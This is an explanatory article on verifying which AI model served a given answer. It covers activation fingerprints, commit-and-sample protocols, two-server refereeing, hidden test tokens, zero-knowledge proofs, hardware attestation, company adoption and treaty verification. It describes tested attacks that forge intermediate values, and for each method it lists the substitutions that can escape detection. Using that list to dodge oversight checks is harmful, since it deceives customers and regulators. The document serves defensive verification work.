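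If the auditor can't reproduce the provider's hardware and batches exactly, rounding makes the two runs differ slightly. The provider can then send a *fingerprint* of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. One way to make a fingerprint is to give each activation a random plus or minus sign and add them up. With the activations 2, −1, 3 and 5 and the signs +, −, + and −, the sum is 2 + 1 + 3 − 5 = 1. Rerunning the same model might give 1.02, while a different model would probably give a very different sum. The auditor can compare a few such sums instead of thousands of activations.

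The DiFR project uses a version of this method called Activation-DiFR. According to MATS, a research training programme, it needed just two output tokens to detect a model compressed to four bits. A randomly chosen reply from the compressed model looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one in more than 99.9% of comparisons. Activation-DiFR also sent 25–75% less data than existing methods. One of those, TOPLOC, from the company Prime Intellect, makes its fingerprint from the largest activations.

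Fingerprints don't show whether the model wrote the reply. A provider could write a reply by hand, run the approved model over it, and send the real activations. The auditor therefore also has to check that the model would plausibly have chosen each token.

The main obstacle is access to the weights. Anyone with a suitable GPU can rerun an openly available model, but providers rarely hand over secret models. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a report on "double blind" evaluations by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and 29 others found that, as far as they know, no developer of a leading model has ever given its unprotected weights to an outside evaluator who wanted to keep the test questions secret. The project ran a live evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that aimed to protect both sides' secrets.

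A customer can also check an open model without a GPU that could run it. *Maverick* (2026) has the customer's computer delegate the matrix multiplications to a server and test each result. In simplified form, suppose a matrix has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the server has to multiply it by (1, 2). The right result is (17, 23). Beforehand, the customer secretly picked two random numbers, 2 and 3, and used them to combine the rows into one:

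2 × (5, 6) + 3 × (7, 8) = (31, 36).

The customer now combines the server's result in the same way and gets 2 × 17 + 3 × 23 = 103. The stored row also gives 31 × 1 + 36 × 2 = 103, so the result passes. If the server had returned (17, 24), the customer would have got 106 from the result, and the check would have failed. A server that doesn't know the 2 and the 3 can't reliably find a wrong result that passes.

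The customer stores only the combined rows and a little other data. For Llama 4, this is 3.3 gigabytes, compared with about 400 for the weights. The server only runs the model, whereas FlashProve took 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. However, the customer sees what goes into each matrix and what comes out, and enough of these pairs would reveal the weights. Someone trustworthy also has to compute the combined rows from the right model.

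### Recording everything and checking a little

In a *commit-and-sample* protocol, the provider records the intermediate values of a run, puts them into a Merkle tree and sends the top hash with the answer. The verifier then picks a few of these values at random, and the provider opens only those.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, from March 2026, proposes checking randomly chosen paths from a model's output back to its input. Neural networks that behave differently have been observed to produce different intermediate values throughout, so revealing a few of these values is likely to expose a substituted model. Proving time falls from minutes to milliseconds, but the proofs are moderately larger.

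To cheat, a provider would have to run a model that needs less compute, then invent intermediate values that make the answer appear to come from the promised model. The protocol's designers tried this in several ways on Llama-2-7B and on ResNet-18, an image classifier. In one attack, they started from random values and adjusted them step by step. In others, they calculated backwards from the answer or swapped the scores of the output tokens. All the attacks failed, which is encouraging but weaker than a theorem covering every possible attack. A provider that altered only a few values might still escape detection.

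Such a check works best against a provider that cheats to save money and would have to pay a fine. Suppose cheating saves one cent per answer and the auditor checks one answer in a thousand. If a check always catches cheating, a fine above $10 makes it unprofitable. The same fine would hardly deter a lender who wanted to turn down one particular applicant.

CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and LambdaClass, applies the idea to openly available models. The provider keeps its usual GPU software, and recording the values adds 12–14% to the work of serving the model. A routine check of Llama 70B takes the customer 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor, or about two thirds of a second for a 500-token answer.

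With CommitLLM, the provider has to record every answer because it doesn't know which ones somebody will check. If proving an answer takes 80 times as much computing as generating it, the extra computing used for recording would be enough to produce zero-knowledge proofs for about one answer in 600. CommitLLM is therefore the better choice for an open model if many customers want to check their own answers.

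### Two servers and a referee

Another approach is *refereed delegation*, in which the customer sends the same question to two competing servers. If their answers match, the customer accepts the answer. If they don't, a referee finds out which server is wrong without rerunning the whole model.

Each server commits to its results after every step. The referee compares the commitments for the middle step. If they match, the servers first disagree in the second half, and if they differ, in the first. The referee then repeats the comparison within that half. A computation with a million steps needs about 20 rounds to find the first step on which the servers disagree. The referee then computes that one step to see which server was right.

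This works only if the honest server's results are exactly reproducible, because a rounding difference would start a dispute between two honest servers. Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, therefore includes software that fixes the order of the arithmetic. *Towards Verifiable AI* also contains a protocol for two competing servers.

Running the model on two servers takes far less computing than a proof that takes 70 times as much computing as the model itself. But both servers need the weights, so the provider of a secret model would have to entrust it to another company. At least one server also has to be honest. If one firm secretly owns both, it can make them return the same wrong answer, and no dispute will arise.

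### Test tokens in a private prompt

Cryptographers have developed ways for a server to run a model on a prompt it can't read. In one family of these methods, the user splits the prompt into random-looking pieces, and several computers work on the pieces together. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* uses this secrecy to plant test tokens.

The user inserts three test tokens at random places in the prompt, with an instruction that stops them from affecting the real tokens. The server returns the model's scores for every position. The user then compares the test tokens' scores with the correct ones in a list that a trusted party prepared. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a server would have about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing all three positions.

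The method compares two sets of scores by adding up all the differences between them. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, rounding produced a total of at most 10.9 when the same model ran again. Training a model for one more step on one example changed the total by at least 471. A limit between 15 and 20 therefore separates the two cases.

A server that skips half of the 103 tokens passes about one time in eight. If it skips just one, it passes 97% of the time but saves almost no computation. Because it can't read the prompt, it can't pick out an important word to skip.

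In February 2026, the method was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge proof for one run of Llama-2-7B. That advantage has probably disappeared, because FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token, though it ran on newer hardware. The test tokens require public weights, but they are still attractive to users who already want to hide their prompts, because they add very little work to hiding the prompts.

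### Combining the methods

| Method | Whom the verifier must trust | Who holds the weights | Extra computing | What can escape detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody beyond the source of the reference commitment | The provider | About 70–95 times an ordinary run | Changes outside the proved computation |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | The provider | A few per cent | Forgeries made with an extracted key |
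| Rerunning the model | The auditor | The provider and the auditor | One quick pass per checked answer | Changes no larger than rounding differences |
| Commit and sample | Nobody, if the weights are public | Everybody, for CommitLLM | 12–14% for CommitLLM | Small changes in places nobody opens |
| Two servers | At least one of the servers | Both servers | One more run per answer | Errors on which both servers agree |
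| Test tokens | Whoever prepared the list of scores | Everybody | That of private inference | Skipping a small part of the prompt |

These weaknesses differ, so a provider can combine methods. For example, a hospital's provider could attest the machines behind all 5,000 of its daily answers and produce zero-knowledge proofs for 90 of them, chosen at random afterwards. The proofs would take FlashProve about 14 minutes on one GPU. If somebody had extracted a chip's key and replaced the model for 5% of the answers, the 90 proofs would reveal it with 99% probability. An employee without the key couldn't change any answer, because attestation covers them all. Only an attacker who had the key and altered very few answers would probably succeed.

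The attested machine must run the same model version that the proofs cover, or honest answers will fail.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover only what another method leaves unchecked. The test tokens show that a server ran the right model, but not that it drew the next word fairly. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms* suggests a small proof for that draw, since drawing a word takes far less computation than running the model. It also suggests proving the list of correct scores once, so that later users can rely on it without trusting whoever prepared it.

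### What companies use now

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed 20 ways of governing AI systems while they run, using May 2026 documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's Bedrock service. None of the four offered zero-knowledge proofs. Ansari rated the proofs as requiring research and development, meaning roughly five to ten years, because they had worked only for small models and took far too much computing for commercial use.

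The survey came out on September 10. FlashProve followed on November 2 and proved a 400-billion-parameter model, so the survey's point about small models was out of date within two months, and a range of five to ten years now looks too long. The finding about products still holds. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that no laboratory, including Anthropic, currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

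Anthropic had publicly committed to the broader aim earlier in the year, when it promised a prototype of "provable inference". In October it reported that the prototype was finished and renamed the project "inference verification". It explained that the aim is to be highly confident that nobody has tampered with the stream of tokens, and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach because there are several ways to achieve this. The prototype is separate from FlashProve, Anthropic's prover for secret weights and the fastest one published. So Anthropic doesn't regard such proofs as the only way to protect its own service.

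Attestation is closer to commercial use. Ansari considers it possible within two to three years and attributes the delay to companies' product decisions, since the technology exists. Google rents out protected virtual machines, and Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support confidential computing, but none of the four companies let customers use these features to check which model answered them. Google does use attestation within its Private AI Compute service. According to noze, a machine there receives its credentials only after Google has compared its attestation with internal reference values. This protects Google against a compromised machine, but outsiders can't verify much because only Google has the reference values.

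Some signatures are already in commercial use. Anthropic signs the reasoning its models produce before an answer, so its software can confirm that Claude wrote it when a customer sends it back in a later request. Google does something similar for Gemini. Ansari notes that outsiders can't use these signatures to verify where a text came from. Ordinary logs don't help much either. Bedrock doesn't log requests by default, and noze observes that a log shows that a request took place but not which weights answered it.

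Start-ups are trying to sell proofs to AI laboratories. Attestable has raised 20 million dollars and employs 15 people, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. Its chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, wants AI companies to use its proofs to show third parties that they are keeping their systems secure. Lagrange (2025) reported at the end of 2025 that it had released its DeepProve system and proved complete runs of large language models.

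### Blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain without a central operator. If a contract on it pays out according to an AI model's answer, those computers would all have to rerun the model to be sure of the result, which is impractical. The model's operator may also be an anonymous individual with a spare GPU. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms* notes that such networks often don't vet their providers strictly, so users may have no reputation or legal contract to rely on.

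Short proofs suit blockchains because every computer on the network can check them quickly. For small models, elliptic-curve proofs can be only a few kilobytes long. FlashProve's 19-megabyte proofs are too large for most blockchains to store, so a large model would need recursion to shrink its proof first.

Gensyn makes the computation repeatable instead. Its service Judge evaluates results with an AI model that the parties agreed on beforehand. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn's Judge* (2026) reports that every run can be reproduced bit for bit. Anyone who doubts a result can therefore repeat the run, and Verde can settle a dispute. This suits openly available models, which are common on such networks. A lender with a secret formula couldn't use this method without showing the formula to everyone who reruns the computation.

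### Regulators and treaties

Regulators have so far paid more attention to how developers train models than to which model answers a request. Ansari compares the computing thresholds in the EU AI Act, a former American executive order and emerging British rules, and finds that all of them depend on training. None creates a duty that applies when the model runs. A regulator would need new rules as well as new technology to require proof that a company serves only approved models.

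Agreements between states are harder to verify because each side has to assume that the other controls its own data centres and has excellent engineers. Ansari found none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that states might want to verify that others evaluate the risks of powerful models before deploying them widely. It proposes six largely independent approaches, including security features in the chips and separate monitoring devices, so that verification could still work if one failed.

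*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* chooses rerunning computations as its provisional first plan. Devices on the network cables would record what goes in and out of the computers, and inspectors would later rerun a random sample in a facility with no outside connection. This isolation would let inspectors use secret weights without leaking them. Zero-knowledge proofs are the second plan, to be adopted if they mature and become the better choice.

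Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue for zero-knowledge proofs because a few companies own the designs of the protected chips, and a state can't let its security depend on a foreign company's supply chain. Chips designed for verification would take six to ten years and would usually leave the same dependence. An open design would remove it but take even longer, because countries would first have to agree on the design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their own system for proofs about training to take about three years. They note that earlier researchers judged such proofs impractical, and that one estimate of the overhead for training was about 500,000 times. They expect an overhead of only 2–10% on training itself, plus the overhead of proving the steps that an inspector picks.

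Cables and power meters are harder to forge than software records, and *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests that outside measurements may be more reliable than a chip's own reports in a data centre run by an adversary. Power consumption gives only a rough idea of what the chips are doing, which helps if the side being inspected worries about espionage. But inspectors couldn't use it to distinguish an approved model from a slightly altered copy. They would need to rerun the model or check a proof.

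### How close are proofs to routine use?

The computing required is a strong argument against zero-knowledge proofs. A service that keeps 1,000 GPUs busy would need roughly 70,000 more to prove everything it did with FlashProve. No company will buy that many when few customers ask for proof. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens. For an open model, CommitLLM gives customers a useful check with a small fraction of the computing. For a secret model, a customer who trusts Nvidia can get most of the benefit from attestation.

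People who think proofs are nearly ready for use can point to rapid progress. *AViD Workshop 2026*, summarising research in May, called real-time proofs for the leading models increasingly plausible "in coming years". Six months later, a prototype proved 110 tokens per second on one GPU. Attestable reports proofs of 4 to 8 mebibytes that take less than a second to check, although nobody outside the company has been able to test them. If those figures hold up, proof size and checking time will no longer be serious objections.

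Whether proofs are practical depends mostly on how many answers need one. Proving every reply of a popular chatbot is impractical and would remain so after another tenfold improvement. Proving a disputed answer or a daily sample of 90 answers is affordable now, although for a large secret model, someone would still have to turn a research prototype into maintained software.
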